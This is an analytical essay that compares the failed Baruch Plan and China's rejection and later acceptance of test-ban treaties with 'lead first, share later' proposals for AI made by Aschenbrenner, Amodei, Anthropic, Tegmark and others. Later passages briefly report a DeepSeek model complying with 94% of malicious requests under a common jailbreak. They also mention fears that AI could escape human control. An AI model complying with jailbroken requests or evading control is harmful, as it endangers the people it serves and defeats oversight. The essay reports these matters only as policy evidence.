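Two years later, Soviet officials repeated in private some of the objections that Gromyko had made in public. The *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948) allowed the Soviet delegation to hold exploratory discussions of a proposal for national quotas on mining atomic minerals and producing atomic energy, but not to accept quotas in place of a ban on atomic weapons. It warned that quotas would lead to demands for an international control body, which would "certainly be turned into a tool of the Anglo-Americans". Because the directive was an internal instruction, Soviet officials probably believed this warning.

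Someone then added a condition by hand, so that the directive said the control body would become a tool of the Anglo-Americans "in the absence of a prohibition of atomic weapons" and while they had a large quantity of bombs (the Americans had about fifty in 1948). With this addition, the objection was to the order of steps, and an international body might have been acceptable once the United States had disarmed. A second handwritten note on the directive reads "approved".

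This is the strongest private evidence that the terms mattered, but it dates from November 1948, when the Soviet Union was nine months from its first test and gave up little by saying that control could follow American disarmament. The drafters also considered whether quotas might be useful as a "means of fighting" the American plan and concluded that they would not be, so they were judging the proposal at least partly by whether it would help defeat that plan.

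### Gromyko's recollection

Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, gave the most direct testimony about Stalin's intentions. Forty years later, he said he was "certain" that Stalin would never have abandoned work on a Soviet bomb. He added that Stalin understood very well that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Holloway quotes the remark from a book that Gromyko's son Anatolii published in 2009, twenty years after his father's death.

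Gromyko is worth taking seriously because he knew Stalin, had conducted the talks, and made a remark that reflects badly on himself. It implies that he spent years promoting a ban his own government did not intend to observe. But he was giving his opinion of Stalin's character, not reporting anything Stalin had told him. He also knew by then that the Soviet Union had built thousands of warheads, which would have made its first bomb look inevitable.

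His second sentence complicates the first. If Stalin refused partly because he thought Truman would never disarm, a more believable American promise might have had some effect. Gromyko's word "certain" suggests he did not think so.

### What other historians add

Campbell Craig and Radchenko are also sceptical of Soviet intentions in their book on the bomb and the origins of the Cold War, which Zaidi and Dafoe cite repeatedly. On their account, Moscow made Gromyko's proposal for propaganda, and perhaps also to learn more about the American programme, without expecting Washington to accept it. Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He thought he could catch up or compensate in other ways, such as with larger conventional forces. With these beliefs, he had little reason to want a plan for preventing an arms race, however fair it was.

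Zubok suggests that much depended on Stalin personally. He speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have chosen "a more accommodating course toward the United States". Nobody can test this, but if he is right, another Soviet government might have bargained seriously over the same offer. Zubok also thinks that Truman's cancellation of lend-lease, the wartime aid programme, may have made matters worse by encouraging those in Moscow who preferred to act alone.

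Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Support for international control was weak in both Washington and Moscow, policymaking was confused, and the two countries' interests clashed in Europe and Asia. They doubt that better-informed policy would have changed the outcome. That would have taken a much larger change, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status or two powers with equal forces.

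They also describe a problem that redrafting the plan could not easily have solved. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have learned where the Soviet mines and plants were, which would have made the plants easier to bomb. The danger was real. Several American generals favoured preventive war in the late 1940s, and their planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States bomb the Soviet atomic plants if Moscow did not accept the Baruch Plan.

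Zaidi and Dafoe overstate the imbalance when they write that the United States would not have reciprocated the survey of Soviet resources, because the survey would have covered American deposits too. The real inequality was that the Americans would still have had their bombs. The Soviet newspaper Pravda concentrated on this in its first detailed attack on the plan, asking why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition.

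The agreement among these historians is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zaidi and Dafoe rely on the others for the Soviet side, which they say historians have studied relatively little.

### Whether Washington meant the offer

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report seems to have been a sincere proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that its drafters thought the plan could work. Truman's commitment is harder to judge. In early 1946 he was interested enough to let his officials develop a proposal, but he lost interest by the middle of the year, once he had decided that concessions were the wrong answer to an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that from then on his administration negotiated only for propaganda.

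Baruch saw the monopoly as a reason not to compromise. Williams (2005) quotes him in *The Quick and the Dead* as saying that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", because "we've got it and they haven't". This made sense if the monopoly would last, as many officials thought it would. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was relying partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of world output. Truman took his belief in a long monopoly from Groves. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his team expected the United States to stay ahead for decades and preferred no agreement to a weaker one.

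Baruch was content for Moscow to refuse his plan, but he may well have been willing to carry it out if Moscow had accepted it unchanged. The historian Shane Maddock reports the view that Baruch designed it as an "obvious propaganda ploy", but American security concerns explain Baruch's inflexibility more simply. The Department of Energy notes that American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the international authority or the stages. They believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe while American forces were rapidly demobilising, and they would not give up the atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

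### Whether better terms would have worked

Stalin probably would have built the bomb under any terms Washington was likely to offer. He had started before there was an offer and did not slow down during the talks. He was also willing to wait, choosing at least three more years of American monopoly over a plan that promised to end it. In 1946 Soviet scientists were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor, which casts doubt on Williams's claim that Stalin was close to having a bomb when he rejected the plan.

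This conclusion is uncertain because the Americans never offered to stop making bombs at the start of the process, or to dismantle some of them before surveyors entered the Soviet Union. The fears in the 1948 directive suggest that such an offer would have addressed a real Soviet objection, but no document shows that Stalin would have accepted it.

The reason for the refusal matters more than the refusal itself to anyone using 1946 to predict how a government that is behind will answer a similar offer. Better terms help only if the terms were the obstacle. An early halt to American bomb production would have answered Pravda's complaint, but a leader determined to have his own bomb could have welcomed the halt and kept building. If Stalin refused because he did not believe Truman would ever disarm, a fairer timetable on paper would not have helped much either, and Truman would have had to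 take an early step that was hard to reverse.

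## China's rejection of the 1963 test ban and its later change of course

Stalin's refusal is only indirect evidence of how Beijing reads offers of restraint from a stronger power. China faced such an offer itself in the summer of 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud. After building an arsenal, it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 1996, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

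### What the treaty prohibited

The three governments initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963 and signed it on 5 August. The text is in the UK government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964). Each party promised not to set off nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It could still test underground if no radioactive debris crossed its borders. It also promised not to take part in forbidden tests by anyone else, so the Soviet Union could not lawfully help China carry one out. The treaty did not limit making, storing or using nuclear weapons. A party could leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Any amendment needed the consent of all three founding governments.

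The treaty's rules were the same for every country but restricted newcomers most. The three founders had years of results from open-air tests and could keep improving their weapons underground. A country without a bomb still had to find out whether its first design worked, and the simplest way was to explode it on a tower. An underground test needs a deep shaft or tunnel, and instruments that can transmit their readings before the blast destroys them.

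China's premier, Zhou Enlai, said in September 1963 that the nuclear powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because they already had the essential data, according to the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963). He made the same point to a British minister a year later and put the number of American atmospheric tests at almost four hundred, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Zhou Enlai's Discussion with British Minister* (1964). The true figure was a little over two hundred, which was still more than enough to support his argument.

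Zhou's more important error was telling the Kenyans that countries that signed had no right to possess nuclear weapons. The treaty contains no such clause, though it did make a first bomb slower and more expensive to develop. India signed it in 1963 and exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, underground, where the treaty still allowed tests.

### The statement of 31 July 1963

Beijing responded on 31 July, before the signing ceremony, and called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". According to Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963), a hostile article that quotes much of the statement, Beijing accused the three powers of trying to consolidate their nuclear monopoly and tie the hands of the countries they threatened. Beijing also argued that by separating an end to tests from a ban on the weapons, they had made it legal to go on producing, stockpiling and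 using them.

The charge about legality is weak, because a treaty that does not mention production does not change the law on production. The charge of monopoly was much the same as the one Molotov had made against the Baruch Plan in 1946, except that it was now also aimed at Moscow.

China had its own reasons to distrust Moscow. In October 1957 the Soviet Union had secretly agreed to help it build a bomb. On the Chinese account, Moscow tore up the agreement in June 1959 and refused to supply the sample bomb and technical data it had promised. In July 1960 it gave notice that it would withdraw its more than 1,300 experts within a month. So Chinese leaders already knew that a leading country could promise to share a technology later and then not do it. Bargaining theorists call it a commitment problem when a deal fails because one side cannot make its promise about later conduct believable.

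China's leaders were also right that the nuclear powers wanted to stop them from getting the bomb. In the American intelligence memorandum *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963) concluded that the Soviet leadership clearly opposed a Chinese bomb. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on ways to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development. But in August, Washington publicly denied any collusion, as NZPA-Reuter reported in *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*.

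### The Chinese counterproposal

The 31 July statement also contained a proposal, which Zhou (1963), in *Letter to All Government Heads*, repeated word for word two days later. All countries would declare that they would ban and destroy nuclear weapons "completely, thoroughly, totally and resolutely". They would carry this out step by step, starting with four measures:

- dismantling all military bases on foreign soil and bringing home all nuclear weapons kept abroad
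- creating nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and an Asian and Pacific region that included the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan
- ending all trade in nuclear weapons and in the data needed to make them
- stopping all nuclear tests, including underground ones

The proposal resembles Gromyko's of 1946 in its main demand and in its lack of inspection, but differs from it on most other points.

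| Point | Gromyko, June 1946 | China, July 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Use, production and storage of weapons | Prohibits all three | Prohibits all three |
| Testing and trade | Does not mention them | Prohibits both |
| Existing weapons | Destruction within three months | Destruction, along with missiles and other means of delivery; no deadline |
| Plants and laboratories | Leaves them in place | Disbands those that research, test or make weapons |
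| First step | The ban and the destruction of stocks | Foreign bases, nuclear-free zones, trade and tests |
| Inspection | None | None |
| Punishment | Severe penalties under each country's own law | None |
| Who decides | The Security Council approves; half the signatories ratify, including all five permanent members | A conference of the heads of government of all countries |

On paper, China offered to give up more than Gromyko had. His draft would not have restricted the Soviet bomb project until it produced a weapon, whereas the Chinese proposal would have closed China's own weapons laboratories and, by banning all tests, prevented China's first.

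But China would have had to make this sacrifice only if the other governments agreed, and they were never going to. The United States would have had to close every overseas base and put its own territory in a nuclear-free zone as early steps towards a ban that nobody could verify.

Beijing also wanted a different forum. The Security Council had suited Moscow, but the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat at the United Nations, so Beijing proposed a conference of all countries, large and small.

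Zhou later told the Kenyans that talk of a step-by-step approach was a deception. Yet his own proposal also had steps, so his objection was to their order. The treaty began by banning the kind of test China needed, while Beijing wanted to begin by removing the American bases around China. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had also argued about who should go first.

Chinese diplomats took the same line in private. China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, but their ambassadors in Poland met regularly, and the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) describes their meeting of 7 August. The Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, called the treaty a "dirty fraud" and handed over a draft joint announcement that combined the Pacific nuclear-free zone with an American withdrawal from all bases around China. His American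 counterpart, John Cabot, answered that disarmament was impossible without verification. Wang's repetition of the public position is weak evidence that China was sincere, because he was speaking on instructions to an adversary.

Sinha (1964), an Indian official, argued in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* that the whole proposal was tactical, and that Beijing had made extreme demands so that it could justify its own bomb when nobody met them. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, so he was not a neutral observer. He based his case in part on the claim that China's earlier calls for a nuclear-free Asia had never included a promise to give up its own bomb, but the 1963 text did include one.

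He had better evidence from the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, who told Japanese journalists in October 1963 that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power". If China wanted the weapons partly for prestige, a fairer test ban would not have satisfied it.

### From the first test to the treaties

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, said that China wanted to break the nuclear monopoly and would never use nuclear weapons first. It argued that the nuclear powers would become less "haughty" once their opponents had the bomb too, which would make a complete ban more likely.

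Beijing again called for a world summit but proposed a different first step. In 1963 its opening measures had included an end to all tests. Within fifteen months it had dropped this from its first steps and asked only that the nuclear powers, and countries about to join them, promise not to use their weapons. China had just carried out one test and would need many more.

In 1968 the nuclear powers offered another treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other states give up the bomb and accept inspection. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament. This is close to a lead-then-share proposal. Beijing condemned the treaty as discriminatory for years, even though it favoured China, which qualified as a nuclear-weapon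 state because of its 1964 test.

Moscow had moved in the same direction once it had an arsenal. It drafted its own non-proliferation treaty in September 1965 and later co-sponsored the final text with Washington (Shaker, 2016). It had also started using the American argument of 1946. In *Reply to Peking* (1963), the Soviet government agreed that destroying all nuclear weapons would have been better than a partial test ban, but defended the partial ban as a useful step.

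China changed more slowly. In a statement that the United Nations circulated in 1971, seven years after China became a nuclear power, it still attacked the 1963 treaty and denied that a few nuclear countries had any right to settle such questions among themselves.

China changed its conduct before it changed its principles. It held its last atmospheric test in 1980 and announced in 1986 that it would hold no more. It never signed the 1963 treaty, but it now followed the treaty's main rule. Like the Americans, it had stopped testing in the atmosphere once it could test underground. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy, in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992.

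Negotiations on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would also prohibit underground tests, began in January 1994. China had publicly supported such a treaty since October 1993. The Chinese Foreign Ministry pointed this out in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996), which announced another test on 8 June 1996. China held its last test on 29 July and began a moratorium the next day. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in September by 158 votes to 3. The ministry notes that China was the second country to sign, after the United States.

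### Why Beijing changed course

Historians and political scientists have offered several explanations. The simplest is that China could accept limits once it had the weapons it wanted. Beijing came close to admitting this in July 1996. According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, it announced that it had built a "streamlined and effective nuclear self-defence force" after more than thirty years of effort. China tested until just before the treaty was ready and then stopped, as a government would if it wanted to finish its programme first.

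But China's arsenal does not explain why it waited until 1992 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty did not require China to give up any warheads, so it could have joined on the same terms in 1970. Having the bomb meant that Beijing would give up little by joining, but it still needed a reason to join.

Economic reform is one explanation for China's change of course. After 1978 Deng Xiaoping's government wanted foreign capital and technology, and it joined the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in 1980. Joining the IAEA made it easier to buy foreign reactors, because sellers wanted assurances that China would use them peacefully. Reform is a good explanation for China's decision to join the agency in 1984, but a weaker one for its decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, when the reforms were already more than thirteen years old.

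Concern for its reputation fits the timing of China's later decisions better. France announced in June 1991 that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear-weapon state outside it. China announced that August that it had decided in principle to join, two years after the killings around Tiananmen Square had badly damaged its standing abroad. In the test-ban talks, the countries it had claimed to speak for since 1963 put pressure on it, and it gave their demands as one reason for its moratorium on testing.

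But the same kind of pressure had failed in 1963. The American spokesman who denied collusion also said that China had exposed itself to the indignation of most of the world's people, and more than a hundred governments signed the treaty within months. China still went ahead with its bomb. Concern for its reputation influenced China only after it could comply without giving up much.

Other scholars emphasise learning. China took its seat at the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980 and needed diplomats and weapons scientists who could follow the technical debates. These specialists got to know their foreign counterparts, and the offices they worked in gained influence during the 1990s. The specialists may have persuaded their leaders that some limits also made China safer.

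The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence for this view, because a permanent halt to testing would preserve a large American lead in test data. China had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand. A government that cared only about catching up might have refused to sign. However, neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it has never entered into force.

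China did not go on to accept many other limits either. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, observes that China's rise as a strategic power has not brought a matching increase in cooperative agreements. If experts had changed Beijing's general view of restraint, more agreements should have followed.

France helps test all these explanations. Time's *The Nonsigners* identifies it as the only country in the Western camp that refused to sign in 1963. It was a democracy and an American ally, but it had tested its first bomb only three years earlier and was still far behind the three founders. Like China, France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and finished a last series of tests in 1996 before signing the comprehensive ban. It had no Maoist ideology to abandon and no opening to the world economy to protect. But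 it shared China's position as a latecomer with a small arsenal, which is the strongest reason to think that position mattered more than ideology.

China's language has changed much less than its conduct. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) still calls for the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons", the wording China used in 1964. China also remains suspicious of American motives. Li (2022), in *Statement by H.E. Amb. LI Song on Nuclear Disarmament*, told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China had joined thirty years earlier, that the United States was "seeking absolute strategic advantage".

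## Western proposals to lead in AI first and share later

In 2024, two writers from the American AI industry proposed bargains for AI that resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both cited nuclear arrangements as a model. Under both proposals, the United States and its allies would first get well ahead in AI, then offer its benefits to countries that accepted their terms.

### Aschenbrenner's offer to the losing side

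Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the spring of 2024 and published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* that June. He expected companies or governments to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by 2030. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted a hundred hours. He thinks the leader could probably find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

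He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, but does not expect it to get one by default. China can build power stations faster, and he thinks its spies could easily steal the key algorithms from American labs. His plan therefore starts with securing the labs and building the largest computing clusters on American soil.

Aschenbrenner proposes making China an offer only once it is clear that the United States will "decisively win". Washington would then guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and a ban on proliferation. A later chapter, *IV. The Project*, sets out fuller terms for a wide group of countries, including non-democracies. They would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they used and accept restrictions on applications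 with military potential. The United States would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them.

Aschenbrenner names no court or agency to decide when the United States has won or whether it has shared enough. He cites the IAEA as a model, which suggests some kind of inspectorate, but he expects the United States to lead in creating the system and to enforce it if necessary. The United States would therefore judge other countries' compliance without any outside body judging its own.

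His model for the inner circle of allies is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. This is an awkward precedent for a promise to share, because three years later the Atomic Energy Act cut Britain off from American bomb research and Britain had to build its own bomb.

Aschenbrenner calls the idea of an early safety treaty with China "fanciful". He argues that if being a few months behind could mean permanent defeat, either side could win outright by secretly starting a crash programme. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating.

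The same reasoning counts against Aschenbrenner's own offer. If China might break a treaty and win before the United States does, the United States could likewise break its promises after winning. China could then do nothing about it, because on his account the winner would be able to disarm the loser. This is a severe commitment problem. The Soviet Union could have abandoned the Baruch Plan partway through and gone back to building a bomb, but a China that accepted Aschenbrenner's deal would depend on American goodwill from the first day.

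### The entente strategy

Four months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He took the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. His current guess at the best approach was for a coalition of democracies to seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

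The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to any country that supported its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain and giving up "competing with democracies".

Under this plan, friendly countries would receive benefits as they joined the coalition, before it had won. China would probably be the last to receive them. Amodei gives no date beyond "eventually", and the coalition would decide which countries had done enough to qualify.

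Amodei's terms are also harder for China to accept than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner would guarantee noninterference in China's affairs, so the Communist Party could expect to stay in power if Washington kept its word. Amodei offers no such guarantee. He hopes that democracies will use their superior AI to win an "information war", with services that autocracies cannot block or monitor, and that AI advisers will help dissidents undermine repressive governments. At best, he writes, the result could be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a Communist government would hardly find that outcome attractive.

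He is also unclear about which benefits the coalition could withhold. Earlier in the essay he says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for poor countries, and he guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest within five to ten years of powerful AI. If medicines and economic growth spread that widely anyway, countries would gain little extra by supporting the coalition. Withholding those benefits from countries that refused would cause some of the harm he warns against.

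### The nuclear precedent

Amodei compares his proposal for sharing AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to share civil nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner goes further and says that trading peaceful technology for nonproliferation is the only path "that's been shown to work".

Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace offer worked fairly well with countries that were not America's main rivals. Most governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and never built a bomb. But the Soviet Union already had the bomb when Eisenhower made the offer, and China later built one. The precedent therefore supports an AI offer to countries such as Brazil or Indonesia much better than one to China, the only country both writers treat as a serious competitor.

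Sharing nuclear technology also risked spreading weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Peaceful and military uses of AI would be at least as hard to separate, because the same model can help design a drug or a weapon.

### Anthropic's paper of May 2026

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028 and the gap is growing. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems have spread through much of the world.

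The difference depends mostly on compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output, measured by total processing performance, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic estimates that American models are "at least several months" ahead, and blames loopholes for the lead not being larger.

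It wants Washington to do three things:

- stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment
- punish and prevent "distillation attacks", in which Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own on them
- promote exports of American AI to the rest of the world

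Anthropic addresses these requests to American policymakers. It does not ask China to agree to anything at this stage, and it promises China no share of the benefits. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety where possible, but thinks they would be most productive while the United States has a large advantage. In the good scenario, the lead gives Washington leverage to "incentivize cooperation" from Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. Anthropic does not say what Washington would offer in return.

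Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. Its account includes no equivalent of the moment Aschenbrenner described, when the United States would have won and would owe China a deal.

The paper explains how to get a lead in much more detail than the 2024 essays did, but it drops most of the sharing. Other countries would buy American AI, while China would be offered only talks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since Chinese labs compete with it and often charge less.

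### The case for a lead

Aschenbrenner's main argument for getting ahead is about safety, and it does not depend on sharing anything. He expects a dangerous period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and researchers may need to stop for several months to check that they can still control the new systems. A country could stop for that long if it had a two-year lead, but probably would not dare to with a lead of only two months.

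Anthropic similarly argues that companies and regulators might skip precautions if Chinese labs were close behind. It also doubts that Chinese labs would be careful if they led. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models.

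These figures are good evidence that Chinese developers were doing less to prevent misuse. They provide little evidence about who would be better at controlling a superintelligent system, which nobody has yet had to do. A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic proposes a rule that would make the United States do so once it was far enough ahead, and a government that had just won such an advantage might prefer to extend it.

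The second benefit of a lead is bargaining power, because a country that is far ahead can offer more and threaten more. Yet the United States could not get an agreement on the Baruch Plan even with a monopoly on the bomb. Leverage is useful only if the other side believes that conceding will leave it better off, and a growing American lead makes it harder for China to enforce American promises.

All three texts also warn about authoritarian misuse. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse. Aschenbrenner fears that robotic police and soldiers would remove this check and make a dictatorship permanent. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition on a large scale.

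This is a good reason for democracies not to fall behind, because the most powerful AI would be dangerous in the hands of a government that few people could resist. It gives less reason to expect a 12- to 24-month lead to protect people inside China, whose government could still use last year's models to watch them and would eventually get this year's capabilities.

### Tegmark on the race

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked Amodei's strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024). He argues that if the West tries to race ahead, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects both sides to lose if either builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He defines AGI as AI that can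 perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans.

Tegmark's conclusion follows from one premise, that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If that is true, it does not matter whether a democracy or a dictatorship gets there first. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also accept that AI could escape human control, and differ from him mainly in expecting to prevent it.

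Tegmark proposes that each country set binding safety standards for AI at home, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. They could not deploy AGI until they had given a quantitative guarantee that it was safe. He thinks the United States and China would each do this out of self-interest and could then press other countries to follow.

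Neither government would have to trust the other's promises at first, so the plan partly avoids the commitment problem. But it works only if both governments share Tegmark's premise. If Beijing or Washington thinks its own engineers could control AGI, it will want to build it first. Aschenbrenner had raised this difficulty in June, arguing that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also understand how much power it offers.

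A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that he and Amodei really disagree about which danger is more likely. Someone who thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than losing control of AI could reasonably prefer the entente strategy. This is probably a fair account of their disagreement, although Amodei's strategy still needs a reliable way to control the AI it would depend on.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that predicting a national security race can help cause one. Aschenbrenner says his claims about a future government project are mainly descriptive. But he also told American readers that they had to win, in essays that anyone in Beijing could read.

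### Ding on the closing window

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven assumptions of Anthropic's 2026 paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the 360th issue of his newsletter on Chinese AI. The most important one for whether to lead first and share later is that the next two years will decide the competition.

Ding says that forecasts of transformative AI keep slipping. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects it by 2028. The slip is only a year or two, so it does not discredit the forecast by itself. Ding's better argument is against Anthropic's claim that a government could put a new military capability into use within weeks. He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and mattered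 most for communications, transport and logistics.

If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a short lead in 2028 is worth much less. The drawbacks of chip export controls also matter more, because China has time to develop its own advanced chips and build supply chains that Washington cannot cut off. And the United States has less reason to postpone negotiations until it is further ahead.

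Anthropic had anticipated part of this, arguing that China was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began and that there is little sign of it catching up. As an example of AI's rapid effect, Anthropic also says that Firefox's developers, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A reader of Ding's newsletter made the related complaint that Ding gives only a sentence to the possibility of AI speeding up its own development.

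The Firefox example is a problem for Ding's argument, but a limited one. A browser company can adopt a new tool quickly because it works entirely in software, whereas an army also has to buy equipment, retrain people and change how units work together. Rapid effects therefore seem most likely in cyber operations, and Ding's historical evidence still applies to many other military uses of AI.

Ding also questions whether close competition makes AI less safe, and whether China would adopt AI faster. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. He welcomes Anthropic's wish for safety talks but says that tighter chip controls will undermine them, especially if governments later want to verify an agreement using features built into chips. Such verification would be harder if China no longer used chips from American suppliers. He accepts that the controls might still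 be worth it, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback.

### Plan A and the joint laboratory

Two other proposals do not require either country to keep a lead. In July 2026 Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. *AI 2040* calls this policy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It projects that someone would build superintelligence in 2030 without a deal, while in its scenario superintelligence arrives in 2040.

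Plan A makes all AI research public, so that governments can see what developers are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each of the two countries also keeps its newest computers where the other could destroy them, an arrangement Plan A calls "mutually assured compute destruction". A government that broke the deal would therefore risk losing the computers it needed to benefit from cheating.

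Larsen and his colleagues doubt that a lead in the AI race would give the winner time to reduce the danger. They do not expect the winner to be far ahead, or to slow down voluntarily. They also worry about what the winner would do with its power, even if it could control its AI.

Plan A would benefit China greatly and early, giving it access to American research and its companies time to catch up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that this makes the plan unacceptable in Washington. He adds that Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as "technologically enforced containment". If he is right, any change that makes a deal more acceptable to one government would make the other less likely to sign.

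*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, by one of the plan's authors, answers a similar criticism by arguing that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal than the leader. He accepts that this would change if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The Soviet Union in 1946 fits this exception because it was behind but expected to catch up. He also describes the plan as fairly loose, with governments settling many disputes case by case. No single body would judge compliance, and the two countries could easily disagree about what the evidence showed.

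In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries build the best AI together. They think disarmament has little appeal, because countries that gave up advanced AI would lose its medical and economic benefits along with its military uses. But the leading country could give up its advantage at any time by sharing its best model, because a model is computer code that its owner can copy at almost no cost.

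A simple promise to share would not be believable, since either country could hand over a weaker model and keep a better one secret. So the two governments would merge a leading lab from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and direct their AI investment to the merged lab. Each government would get its own version of the same base model. They would also divide the compute for running models roughly equally, because a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies of the model.

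The exchange would be simultaneous, so neither country would have to wait for the other to keep its word. It would also reduce the risk that a country losing the race attacks the leader while it still can, a risk Aschenbrenner recognises in his own plan.

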